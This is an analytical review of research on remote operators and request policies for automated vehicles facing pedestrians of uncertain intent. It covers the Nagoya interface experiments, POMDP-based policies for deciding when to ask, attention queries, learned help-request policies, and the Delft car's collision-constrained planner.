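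- With the touchscreen, she switched it by touching the pedestrian's box, which turned blue.

Between alarms, participants played Tetris on a phone for 90 to 120 seconds, and the three highest scorers won extra snacks. The game kept their eyes off the road, so they were all about equally distracted before each judgement. A remote operator who has just been dealing with another car may be similarly distracted.

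The software took its recognition data from the simulator instead of from sensors, showed the operator one unpredictable pedestrian at a time, and always followed the operator's answer. Most importantly, Kuribayashi and colleagues did not implement the emergency braking, so nothing corrected the operators' wrong answers. This is useful for measuring operators, but it leaves the backup that the design relies on untested.

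### What the numbers support

| | Pedal | Pedal with display | Button | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless pedestrian: car kept going / stopped | 46 / 7 | 47 / 10 | 39 / 14 | 48 / 5 |
| Crossing pedestrian: car stopped / kept going | 50 / 4 | 48 / 6 | 45 / 8 | 49 / 4 |
| Reported accuracy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Average speed near harmless pedestrian (km/h) | 29.7 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
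| Lowest speed near harmless pedestrian (km/h) | 18.3 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 23.3 |
| Speed fluctuation (km/h) | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Shortest time to collision (s) | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 3.50 | 3.06 | 1.61 | 1.83 |

The touchscreen came out most accurate, but its lead over the plain pedal amounts to two errors: nine in 106 encounters against eleven in 107. Both interfaces produced exactly four failures to stop for someone who wanted to cross. Kuribayashi and colleagues report no significance test for accuracy. (Their decimals also differ by about a hundredth from what the counts give for every interface except the button.)

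The gap between the touchscreen, with nine errors, and the button, with 22, is more convincing. A rough test that treats every encounter as independent gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02. That overstates the evidence, because each person contributed about six encounters per interface and this is the largest gap among the six possible pairs of interfaces.

Of the four driving measures, only speed fluctuation differed significantly between interfaces (p = 0.028). Speed was steadier with the touchscreen than with the pedal (p = 0.045), the pedal with display (p = 0.018) or the button (p = 0.010). Kuribayashi and colleagues describe this as an advantage of cooperative recognition, but the button also uses cooperative recognition and was no steadier than the pedals. Testing four measures at the 5% level also gives up to a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

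The researchers concede that they found only a trend on safety. They measured the shortest time to collision, which is the time the car would have taken to reach the crossing pedestrian at its current speed. The averages hardly differ, and the interfaces performed alike below 1.5 seconds, the range the researchers treat as critical.

The results for effort are stronger. On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated the touchscreen as less work overall than the pedal (p = 0.001) or the pedal with display (p = 0.020). They also rated the button as less work than the plain pedal (p = 0.012). Participants finished their interventions much faster with the button or touchscreen (p = 0.001 against either pedal method), but the pedal methods were bound to take longer because participants had to hold the pedal down until the car had passed. The time they took to begin responding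 did not differ significantly between interfaces (p = 0.18). The experiment didn't separately measure the time spent thinking, which would limit how many cars one operator could serve.

People liked the button best, even though they made the most mistakes with it. A company that chose a control by asking its operators which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

The accuracy figures also overstate how well all four interfaces worked, because a car counted as having kept going if its speed stayed above 1 km/h. A car that passed the man with the phone at 5 km/h would count as a success. An answer within the six seconds would have prevented any braking, but the lowest speed averaged only 18 to 23 km/h on a road where the car cruised at 40 to 50, so many useful answers must have come after the braking started. Some participants said they had trouble judging intentions from far away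 and wanted to magnify the picture, so they may have waited until they could see the pedestrian more clearly.

### Why more information did not help

Kuribayashi and colleagues expected operators to do better when they could see what the ADS had recognised. The two pedal interfaces differ only in this display, so comparing them tests that expectation. Participants made 16 errors with the display and 11 without it, and neither their response times nor their workload ratings were better with it.

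The paper's explanation is divided attention. With the display, the operator looks at the screen to see the car's prediction, looks at the road to check it, and then uses a foot or thumb to work a separate control. The touchscreen puts the pedestrian, the prediction and the control in one place. The results fit this explanation, but nobody tracked the participants' eyes, and the difference between the pedal interfaces is small enough to be due to chance.

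The display was of some use, because without it some participants took a long time to work out why the car was braking. Others complained that the box hid the pedestrian they were supposed to judge. An earlier simulator study from the same group, *A Comparison of Methods for Sharing Recognition Information and Interventions* (2021), found that shared recognition information helped 11 participants avoid needless braking for pedestrians and for litter in the road. The later experiment suggests that the benefit depends on where the information appears and how the operator replies to it.

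### When the operator wrongly clears a pedestrian

We can apply the touchscreen's error rates to the 1,000 invented pedestrians. With the cautious threshold, the car asks the operator about all 300 people it flags. The operator wrongly clears 4 in 53 of those who will cross and fails to clear 5 in 53 of those who won't.

| | Needless stops | Crossing pedestrians the car does not slow for |
|---|---|---|
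| Cautious ADS alone | 251 | 1 |
| Bold ADS alone | 20 | 10 |
| Cautious ADS with operator | 24 | about 5 |

The operator prevents nine in ten needless stops, and the car misses half as many crossings as the bold ADS does. This is an improvement on moving the threshold, but Kuribayashi and colleagues overstate the result when they say the design solves the trade-off. The car misses about four more crossings with the operator than the cautious car does alone, and the operator has to answer 300 questions.

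Those four misses in 53 encounters are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Half of the doubtful pedestrians in the experiment wanted to cross, compared with only one in six in the invented example. An operator who keeps clearing people who don't want to cross may start clearing everyone.

If the operator wrongly says that a pedestrian won't cross, the car has to rely on emergency braking. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits her at about 31 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. If the operator had not answered, the car would already have been stationary. Stopping by default means the operator doesn't have to answer instantly, but it protects the pedestrian only until the operator overrides it.

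A wrong "not crossing" answer would do less harm if the car slowed to 30 km/h to pass the pedestrian instead of continuing at 50. At 30 km/h it could stop in under 6 metres, and it would lose only a few seconds by slowing down. Participants in the experiment, however, were instructed to maintain cruising speed as much as they safely could.

The simulated pedestrians also waited for the car to stop before they crossed. When an operator wrongly judged that one would not cross, the car failed to give way but did not necessarily come close to hitting her. A real pedestrian who expects the car to yield might already be in the road.

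### Moving the operator out of the car

This design closely resembles perception modification, an approach from research on remote operation. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a version in which the car sends the remote operator video, a list of detected objects and a map of occupied space. The operator draws a polygon around a false or negligible detection, and the ADS treats that area as free.

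This works for an empty bag, but a pedestrian can walk out of the polygon, and the car should never treat her as empty space, even while she stays inside it. The operator needs to correct the car's prediction of her movement without changing its detection of her, as the Nagoya participants did.

Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, asked eight specialists to rate six forms of remote help in five situations. The specialists expected perception modification to take the least time, demand the least mental effort and cope best with an unstable network. They rated it lowest for controllability, partly because an operator generally cannot change an answer after sending it. They preferred remote driving where the situation keeps changing or the car has to negotiate with other road users. A hesitant pedestrian involves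 both, but none of the five situations centred on one. The ratings are also opinions about recorded scenes in which the car had already stopped.

The Nagoya interface avoids the controllability problem because its operator could switch the prediction back until the car had passed. A remote operator could do the same only if she kept watching. That would keep her from helping other cars, and it might count as remote driving under the British definitions.

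Delay makes an unrevised answer riskier. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that asks whether it can enter a junction before a pedestrian reaches the crosswalk. The right answer changes from "proceed" to "stop" while the reply is on its way. The paper's tests in the CARLA simulator used simulated operators and conflicts between vehicles, so the results are weak evidence about pedestrians or everyday crash rates. In the right-turn conflict, operators who judged the scene as it looked when the car asked caused collisions in 81% of trials with a delay of 0.2 seconds and 97% with 0.4 seconds. When the operators could see how the risk would grow during the delay, the figures were 9% and 73%, so the extra 0.2 seconds removed most of the benefit. A car should therefore discard a "not crossing" answer if the pedestrian has moved since the image the operator judged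 was taken.

The picture will usually be worse too. The Nagoya participants had a 43-inch view of the road and still struggled to read distant pedestrians, while a remote operator depends on compressed video sent over a mobile network. *SEG-JPEG* (2026), which proposes a way to send usable images over weak connections, lists failure to notice a pedestrian among the dangers. Its images are greyscale with pedestrians coloured red, which should help an operator find the woman at the kerb but won't show which way she is looking.

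Some of the changes favour cooperative recognition. Pedals work poorly at a distance. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote help at road works, cites earlier research that would limit remote takeovers to cars moving below 10 mph or already on the shoulder. A one-word answer needs no continuous control, so the gap between the touchscreen and the pedal would probably widen if the operator were remote. If the connection fails, the car makes the stop it had already planned.

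The fixed six-second warning suits a remote operator less well. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that present sensors may not recognise early enough that a pedestrian's intentions are unclear, and waiting for a free operator could use up all six seconds. Asking later gives the operator a better view. At 10 metres the pedestrian looks 13 times as tall as she did at 133, but by then the car has made the stop that the question was meant to avoid. Any fixed warning time is a compromise between giving the operator a clear view and getting her answer early enough to be useful. In a later study, the same group had the ADS plan when to ask.

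## Deciding when to ask by modelling the operator

The fixed six-second warning that Kuribayashi and colleagues used ignores the ADS's confidence and whether the operator is ready to answer. The simplest alternative is to ask whenever the ADS's confidence falls below a threshold, but this still ignores the operator. More elaborate policies estimate the operator's attention, try to increase it, or use past requests to learn when help is worthwhile.

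### Asking when confidence is low

*Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy* (Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of measuring a robot's confidence. Its evidence is mostly about the robot's software. A simulated four-legged robot had to find a tennis ball in a small maze without stepping on a trap. It learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each action (turn left, turn right or go forward) in each state (its position and heading). The researchers stopped the training early, so that about 8% of its chosen actions did not lead to the ball within 30 moves. The robot then asked for help in the 15% of states where its confidence was lowest.

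- Count of examples is the number of training runs in which the robot visited the state.
- Choice difficulty is the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. A small gap means low confidence.
- Gaussian choice difficulty uses the same gap, but replaces each value with the 90th percentile of a bell curve fitted to its estimates.
- Historical upper confidence bound uses the last 20 estimates of a value. The software averages random groups of three, takes the 90th percentile of those averages, and compares it with the current estimate. A large difference means that the estimate was still moving late in training, so confidence is low.

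The last measure worked best. It triggered a request for 82.7% of the wrong actions and made no request for 90.9% of the right ones. Choice difficulty triggered requests for 67.3% of the wrong actions, but it also triggered needless requests where two routes were equally good. Gaussian choice difficulty triggered requests for only 28.9% of the wrong actions. The count did worst overall because the robot had visited the states near its starting point most often, whether or not it had learned to act well there.

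Even the best measure produced many unnecessary requests. In 1,000 states, the robot would choose a wrong action about 82 times and ask for help in 68 of those cases. It would also ask in about 84 of the 918 states where it was right, so more than half of its requests would be unnecessary. Crockett and colleagues summarise the measure with an F1 score of 94.4%, which combines precision and recall for the actions the robot took confidently. But a robot that never asked for help would score about 95.7%, because most of its actions were right. The share of wrong actions caught is therefore more useful than the F1 score.

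Seven people then supervised the robot while playing a card-matching game on another screen. In two minutes the robot found an average of 24.0 balls when it asked for help, and 19.3 when the participants had to notice for themselves that it was in trouble. All seven said that watching for trouble took more mental effort. The sample is tiny, and the reported degrees of freedom fit neither a paired test on seven people nor a comparison of two groups of seven. The direction of the difference is still consistent with the Tempe crash, where the safety driver noticed the danger too late.

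More training would eventually settle the robot's estimates in the maze, where nothing else moves, but a pedestrian who has not made up her mind stays unpredictable however much the ADS has trained. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore measures both epistemic uncertainty, about unfamiliar states, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it uses to flag actions that may be unsafe. The software asks an expert when either exceeds a threshold based on recent readings, and a budget limits the total number of requests. This threshold could rise on a street where everything is confusing and suppress requests where help would be most useful.

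*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that hands control to an expert controller when predicted "fear" exceeds an adaptive threshold. The driving software also learns from the controller's actions. Both 2026 studies use expert help in training, where the expert can be another program. A policy for requesting help on the street also has to consider whether a person is free, awake and looking at the right screen.

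### Planning with hidden facts

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) sets out the standard parts, which fit the woman at the kerb as follows:

- The states are the possible situations. Here each state combines her crossing intention with the operator's attention, and the ADS sees neither directly.
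- The actions are to go, wait or ask.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state after an action. For example, an attentive operator may become distracted.
- The observations are what the ADS can measure, such as a step towards the road, the direction of the operator's gaze, or her answer. An observation model gives the probability of each one in each state.
- The rewards score what happens. They can simply be the losses from collisions, waiting and asking, with a minus sign.

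The ADS keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of future rewards. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the ADS updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid a, s')\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid a, s'')\sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

*T* is the transition model and *Z* is the observation model. The sum in the numerator predicts how the situation has changed since the last update. Multiplying by *Z* then gives more weight to the states in which the new observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

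Because the model plans several steps ahead, an action can be worth taking for the information it provides. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes a planner for a car that does not know whether a pedestrian intends to cross, or whether she is "reckless" or "cautious". The planner's policy gathers information about her intention when that information is valuable. The car could also gather it by asking a remote operator, but it cannot directly observe the operator's reliability either.

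The Nagoya group used this approach in *Intervention Request Planning with Operator Capability Model* (2023) to schedule requests about pedestrians based on an operator's hidden state.

### A request that pays now but not two seconds later

A small invented example shows what the operator's hidden state adds. Take the stationary car from the first section, with a collision costing 1,000, a wait 20 and a request 2, and a 0.1 chance that the woman steps out. Asking the operator described there, who is attentive, costs 7.76 on average. Now suppose that a distracted operator misses 30% of crossings and raises false alarms for 30% of people who stay put. Asking her costs

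$$2 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 1000 + (0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3) \times 20 = 38.8$$

If *b* is the probability that the operator is attentive, the expected penalty for asking is 38.8 − 31.04*b*. The penalty for waiting is 20, so asking is better only if *b* is above about 0.61.

At first the ADS puts *b* at 0.8. Asking carries a penalty of about 14.0 and is the best choice. Suppose the car waits two seconds before asking. During the wait, an attentive operator stays attentive with probability 0.9, and a distracted one recovers with probability 0.2. Before any new observation, *b* falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and asking would still be the best choice.

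Then a camera at the operator's desk shows her looking away from the screen. Attentive operators do this 20% of the time, and distracted ones 70%. The updated belief is

$$b' = \frac{0.2 \times 0.76}{0.2 \times 0.76 + 0.7 \times 0.24} = 0.475$$

Asking now costs about 24.1, so the car should wait.

| | Belief that the operator is attentive | Expected cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
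| Now | 0.80 | 14.0 | ask |
| Two seconds later, eyes on screen | 0.89 | 11.0 | ask |
| Two seconds later, eyes elsewhere | 0.475 | 24.1 | wait |

A confidence trigger would send the request in all three rows, because the car's uncertainty about the pedestrian is the same in each.

The result depends on how much distraction worsens the operator's answers. If she missed only 10% of crossings when distracted, the expected loss from asking her would be 19.2. Asking would then be worthwhile whether or not she was distracted, so tracking her attention would not change the decision. Designers therefore need separate error rates for attentive and distracted operators. The Nagoya interface experiment could not provide these because all its participants played Tetris before each judgement.

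### When the reward produces the wrong requests

A planner chooses actions that score well under its reward function, even if its designers didn't intend them. The Nagoya planner made inappropriate requests because its reward was badly chosen, and the group had to correct the reward.

In the invented example, this could easily happen if a designer added a reward of 5 for every answer to teach the planner that answers are useful. With an attentive operator, the penalty for asking would fall from 4 + 37.6*p* to −1 + 37.6*p*, where *p* is the chance that the pedestrian steps out. Asking would then have a lower penalty than going even when *p* is zero, so the car would stop to ask about people who are certain to stay put. The remedy is to penalize use of the operator's time and to reward an answer only through the delay or collision it prevents.

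Choosing reward sizes is also difficult in planners that never consult a human. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combined a POMDP planner with automatic emergency braking and tested it on standard European safety scenarios. Its behaviour ranged from driving so cautiously that it never needed the emergency brake to passing roadside obstacles faster and always needing it. The researchers reported that suitable reward parameters were hard to define. Adding an operator requires more of these parameters, including a penalty for interrupting her.

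### Questions that keep a person attentive

In the two-second example, the car doesn't ask the distracted operator for help, but it could try to regain her attention first. If a prompt raised the belief from 0.475 to 0.9, the cost of asking would fall from 24.1 to about 10.9. Waiting costs 20, so the prompt would be worthwhile if its own cost, including the delay, was below about 9.

In *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, build such prompts into the request policy. The human in their work is a driver inside the car but, as in Nagoya, identifies something while the car keeps driving. In an example from a longer report on the same work, a car that cannot identify a half-hidden stop sign asks the driver what it is. If the car recognises the sign but estimates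 that the driver probably isn't paying attention, it may ask anyway.

Pant and colleagues call the unnecessary question an attention query. It can make the driver more attentive, and her answer shows how attentive she is. Unlike with a real question, the car already has the correct answer and can check hers immediately. Similarly, a car might ask a remote operator about a man who is plainly sitting at a bus stop.

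The POMDP's state consists of the driver's attention, high or low, and the time since the last question. The software can choose whether to ask a question to check the driver's attention, but real questions interrupt whenever the car needs help. The driver may answer correctly, answer wrongly or not respond. Attentive drivers tend to answer sooner and more accurately, so a quick correct answer raises the estimated probability that the driver is attentive.

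To estimate the probabilities, Pant and colleagues collected usable data from 39 people who played a ten-minute web game. A car drove along a straight road seen from above, and a new object appeared every ten seconds. For some objects, players had four seconds to choose a label. Half the time they also had to solve arithmetic problems.

The arithmetic slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of correct answers by 7%. Distracted players answered 154 milliseconds faster when an attention query had come ten seconds before the real question. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time. The query did not significantly help undistracted players, nor did it significantly improve distracted players' accuracy.

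The researchers then fitted the POMDP to these data and used it as a simulated driver to test four policies:

| Policy | Real questions answered correctly | Response time (steps of 1.33 s) | Attention queries per real question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 98.2% | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| Ask when attention seems low | 95.9% | 1.54 | 2.90 |
| Random | 95.4% | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| No attention queries | 92.8% | 1.57 | 0 |

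The learned policy asked the fewest attention queries of the three policies that used them, and its simulated driver was the most accurate, scoring 5.4 points higher than with no queries. But that gain is a prediction about people, and the human players' results didn't match it. They answered faster without becoming significantly more accurate, while the simulated driver became more accurate and only about 13 milliseconds faster.

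Pant and colleagues attribute the lack of an accuracy gain to the experiment's timing, which allowed at most one attention query every ten seconds. They may be right, but confirming it would require an experiment with the learned policy and real people. There is also limited evidence that the model resembles a person. It assigned a stretch of the data 4.6 times the likelihood that the best of ten models with random parameters did, but random parameters are a weak baseline.

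The paper's reward function is meant to penalise wrong answers, but the listed settings give the penalty a negative value, so a wrong answer would earn 2 points and a correct one at most 1. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the learned policy reduced errors, but the same mistake in working software would train a car to act in ways that make the operator's answers more likely to be wrong.

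The model also assumes that real questions arrive at random with a constant probability. But pedestrians whose intentions are unclear are more common near schools and busy crossings, which the ADS's map usually shows in advance. The ADS could send an attention query a few seconds before reaching these places and skip most of the others. In a survey, 45 of 56 people said they would accept non-critical questions from their car if this helped in a critical situation, though an operator who answers questions all day might feel differently.

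Another possible source of operator models is *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which uses a POMDP to represent the driver's decisions after a takeover, when she sees the road only partly and with errors. Such a model could help predict what will happen after a request, but it doesn't determine when the car should make one.

### Sharing one operator

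Each policy so far models an operator who serves only one machine. When a remote operator serves several cars, a question from one can delay the answer to another. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a design study for remote operation, the centre assesses each request by urgency, vehicle type and other traits before it joins a queue. Some operators may also be better qualified than others to handle certain vehicles, such as automated buses.

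Research on other tasks suggests other factors the queue could use. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) refers classification decisions to people based on how much work they already have. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes each operator by three capabilities. It starts by assuming each capability could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then compares its estimates of the capabilities with those needed to recover from a robot's failure.

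In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) had robots bid for help from one operator whose relevant traits were hidden. Their method outperformed methods that ignored those traits. The robots did better still when their bids included the value of what a request would reveal about the operator. In a robotaxi centre, one car's request could show that an operator had become slow or careless, and the other cars could then wait or ask somebody else.

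### Learning what help is worth

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of past missions to train a policy for requesting help. They studied robot exploration, not pedestrians or cars. The robot explores unfamiliar ground and sometimes gets stuck or goes over the same area again. It can alert a person, who may place a waypoint to guide it out.

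The researchers describe the problem as a POMDP with two actions, continue and ask. The hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would improve progress. A neural network compresses the recent history of the robot's movement, its progress, the surrounding obstacles and earlier interventions into a summary, which the software uses in place of an explicit belief about the hidden state.

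The network uses that summary to predict how well the robot would progress alone and how much progress would follow if a person helped. These predictions shape what the network learns, but they don't directly trigger an alert. A third output estimates the long-term value of asking and of continuing, and the robot takes the action with the higher value. The training data came from 134 simulated missions, with extra interventions generated by a model of novice and expert operators.

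In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the policy with three simpler ones. Under the threshold policy, the robot asked for help when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Under the score policy, it asked when its predicted progress was below 0.2 alone and above 0.2 with help. The third policy, LinUCB, estimated the reward of each action and added a bonus for uncertainty, but did not plan ahead.

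With simulated experts, the learned policy explored 232 square metres, compared with 199 for the threshold policy, 219 for the score policy and 224 for LinUCB. With simulated novices, it explored 217, compared with 190, 205 and 206 for the other policies in the same order. The researchers then removed two predictions from the training, one of the robot's progress without help and one of its progress with help, and the area explored with novices fell to 199. Restoring only the prediction without help raised it to 216, while restoring only the prediction with help raised it to 204. So for novices, most of the gain in area came from a better estimate of what the robot could do by itself. For experts, each prediction helped, and using both helped more than either alone.

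Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors while checking the labels of objects it had detected. Each completed three ten-minute sessions, in random order:

| | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
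| Recovery time (s) | not applicable | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground than with threshold alerts and interrupted people 37% less often, and participants reported less work. The differences in recovery time (p = 0.056), trust and how useful people found the alerts were not significant. This is the strongest test of a request policy among these studies, because people answered a moving physical robot. But the researchers tried the score policy and LinUCB only in simulation, where the operators responded immediately. The outdoor results therefore don't show that the learned policy beats a simpler rule that also uses the two predictions.

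The reward function could also encourage needless requests. Exploring new ground alone earns the robot 1 point per step. If it asks, a person helps and any progress follows, it earns between 6 and 11 points, even if it would have got free by itself. If nobody answers while the robot is stuck, it still earns 1 point for the alert but loses 1 for staying stuck without alerting anyone, so it has an incentive to keep alerting an operator who doesn't respond. The participants received fewer alerts, so the problem did not appear in practice, possibly because the training method lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the records.

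For a car at a crossing, the two predictions could be the delay if the ADS resolves the situation alone and the delay if an operator answers. But a policy trained only to reduce delay would learn to favour requests likely to get the answer "not crossing", because that answer lets the car go. The reward would need a large penalty for a collision after a wrong answer, and past records would contain few such cases. If one request in 5,000 ended in a collision, a log of 1,400 requests would have about a three in four chance of containing no collisions. The designers would have to estimate the risk from simulation or measured operator errors, because the log would make asking look safer than it is.

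## The Delft research car: planning around pedestrians with a remote driver in reserve

An ADS can also deal with an undecided pedestrian by planning a path that should be safe whether or not she crosses. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (de Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a converted Toyota Prius at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands that does this. A remote driver can take over, but the designers reserve remote driving for scenes the ADS doesn't understand, such as a police officer directing traffic.

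The Delft researchers designed the car for low speeds, in places like car parks and traffic-calmed streets. They tested the vehicle and the remote operator separately, and neither track test included a pedestrian.

### How the car plans

Laser scanners on the roof measure the surroundings. A neural network detects familiar classes such as cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and a second method groups the remaining laser points into "unknown objects". Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, the ADS also predicts a path for the unknown objects, based on their estimated velocity.

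A Kalman filter estimates each object's position and velocity, along with the likely error in both, and extends these estimates four seconds ahead. The prediction for each future moment is a bell curve over positions on the ground, which is wider for later moments.

A single bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly describes where a woman walking towards a kerb will be in two seconds. She will probably be either standing at the kerb or nearly three metres into the road. The filter also has no variable for whether she intends to cross. De Groot's group lists better prediction as future work.

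The planner next looks for several distinct paths. The car can pass each person on the left, pass on the right, or stay behind. The planner tells these options apart by how far the line from the car to the person turns during the planned drive. If the car passes the person, the line makes about half a turn, and its direction shows on which side the car passes. If the car stays behind, the line turns much less.

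The planner improves several of these candidates in parallel, because software that starts from one path to her left may never find a better one to her right. It then picks the path with the lowest penalty among those the car can drive. The penalty rises if the car strays from its route or target speed, or accelerates or steers sharply.

Each candidate also has to respect a limit on collision probability:

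$$\Pr(\text{collision with person } j \text{ at step } k) \le \varepsilon$$

This applies to every person at each of 35 steps, which cover seven seconds. In one dimension, the limit amounts to a minimum distance from the person's predicted position:

$$d_k \ge r + z\,\sigma_k$$

Here *r* is the distance at which the two would touch, *σ* is the spread of the prediction at step *k*, and *z* depends on *ε*, with a value of 2.33 for a limit of 1%. If the spread is an invented 0.2 metres one second ahead and 0.8 metres four seconds ahead, the car needs 0.5 metres of clearance at one second and 1.9 metres at four seconds. The car therefore has to keep further away or arrive later when the ADS's prediction of where someone will be is less certain.

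The car makes a new plan ten times a second, so at 6 km/h it moves 17 centimetres between plans. It needs the wide clearance only for the later moments in each plan, so a gap that looks too narrow now may be wide enough two seconds later. The car can stay behind the woman for now and pass when her movement becomes clearer, without asking anyone whether she will cross.

The abstract describes a limit on the joint probability of collision, meaning the chance of hitting anyone at any point in the plan, but the method only limits the chance of hitting each person at each step, which is a weaker guarantee. Four people and 35 steps give 140 limits. If each is 1%, they add up to 140%, so they don't limit the chance of a collision over the whole plan.

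The real risk would be far lower, because the risks at neighbouring steps largely overlap and the car keeps replanning. But to guarantee a total of 1% by adding up the limits, a designer would have to set each at about 0.007%. In the example, that would widen the clearance four seconds ahead from 1.9 to 3 metres. The guarantee would still depend on the bell curves being accurate.

### Unpredictable people and unfamiliar scenes

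Uncertainty about what a person will do (aleatoric uncertainty) differs from uncertainty about whether the ADS has interpreted the scene correctly (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose engineers separately train ten copies of a prediction program, and each copy estimates the chance that the woman steps out. If all ten estimates are 50%, they match, and the uncertainty is about what she will do. If five are 5% and five are 95%, the average is still 50%, but the copies interpret the scene differently, perhaps because their training data contained few similar scenes.

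If *p̄* is the average of the estimates *pᵢ*, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

In the first case this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and in the second it is 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025. A request policy that uses only the average probability treats both cases the same.

The Delft planner handles the first kind of uncertainty by leaving wider clearances. De Groot and colleagues give the second as a reason for a remote driver to take over, for example when the perception software's epistemic uncertainty becomes too large. Their other examples include new construction missing from the map and emergency crews at an incident.

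This division of labour is sensible because a remote driver knows that a police officer's raised hand means stop. The ADS might correctly predict, with little uncertainty, that the officer will stay where she is, and then plan a path around her, a mistake that a wider clearance would not fix.

But the boundary between the two kinds depends on the software. A filter that uses only position and velocity may not be able to predict what a man looking at his phone beside a parked car will do, while a person can usually see that he isn't about to cross, as the Nagoya participants did. The Delft car would treat its missing information about him as ordinary spread and would not ask for help.

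An epistemic trigger might have responded to the repeated reclassifications in Tempe, but it would still miss mistakes the software made with confidence. The EU project that funded the Delft car worked on this problem. *EVENTS*, a description of the project by the European automated-mobility programme CCAM, emphasises perception software that assesses its own confidence and detects when conditions may impair it.

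### Four pedestrians in a simulator

In simulation, de Groot and colleagues compared their planner with three others: the planner supplied with Autoware (the ADS from the Nagoya experiment), a planner that optimises a single path, and an earlier version of the Delft planner. The earlier version lacked the separate "stay behind" option and the neural network that helps turn rough candidates into drivable paths.

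The simulated car followed a marked route while up to four pedestrians crossed. The published results cover 25 runs, apparently for each planner and number of pedestrians:

| Pedestrians | Planner | Average time (s) | Collisions | Runs out of time | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Autoware | 24.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 2 | Single path | 22.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 2 | Earlier Delft planner | 21.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |
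| 2 | New Delft planner | 21.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 4 | Autoware | 27.9 | 2 | 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | Single path | 26.7 | 1 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 4 | Earlier Delft planner | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 4 | New Delft planner | 23.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |

On an empty route the new planner took 19.4 seconds, so the four pedestrians delayed it by 4.1 seconds, or about one second each. A remote operator who took five seconds to answer a question about one of them would delay the car more than all four did. At these speeds, asking about ordinary pedestrians isn't worthwhile unless it prevents collisions.

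The safety result is much weaker. No collisions in 25 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11% per run. With pedestrians present, Autoware's planner collided in three of 50 runs and the new planner in none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Autoware's planner normally brakes for any nearby obstacle. The researchers considered this behavior uncompetitive, so they reduced the planner's safety margins and made it prefer overtaking to braking. The collisions are therefore not evidence against a car that stops for everyone.

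The two Delft planners performed almost identically. With four pedestrians they differed by half a second, which is small compared with the spread of more than three seconds between runs. The advantage of considering several paths looks more reliable, since both planners were about three seconds faster than the single-path planner.

The paper describes the pedestrians only as "randomized crossing pedestrians", without specifying whether they hesitated, turned back or reacted to the car. If all of them crossed, the planner had to handle uncertainty about where and when they would walk, but not about whether they would cross.

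### Two track tests and no handover

The team then drove the Prius on a closed track with no pedestrians. In autonomous mode it steered around static obstacles and a moving dummy cyclist. De Groot and colleagues report that it did so safely and efficiently over "many runs", but they don't give the speeds, the clearances, or the number of runs or failures.

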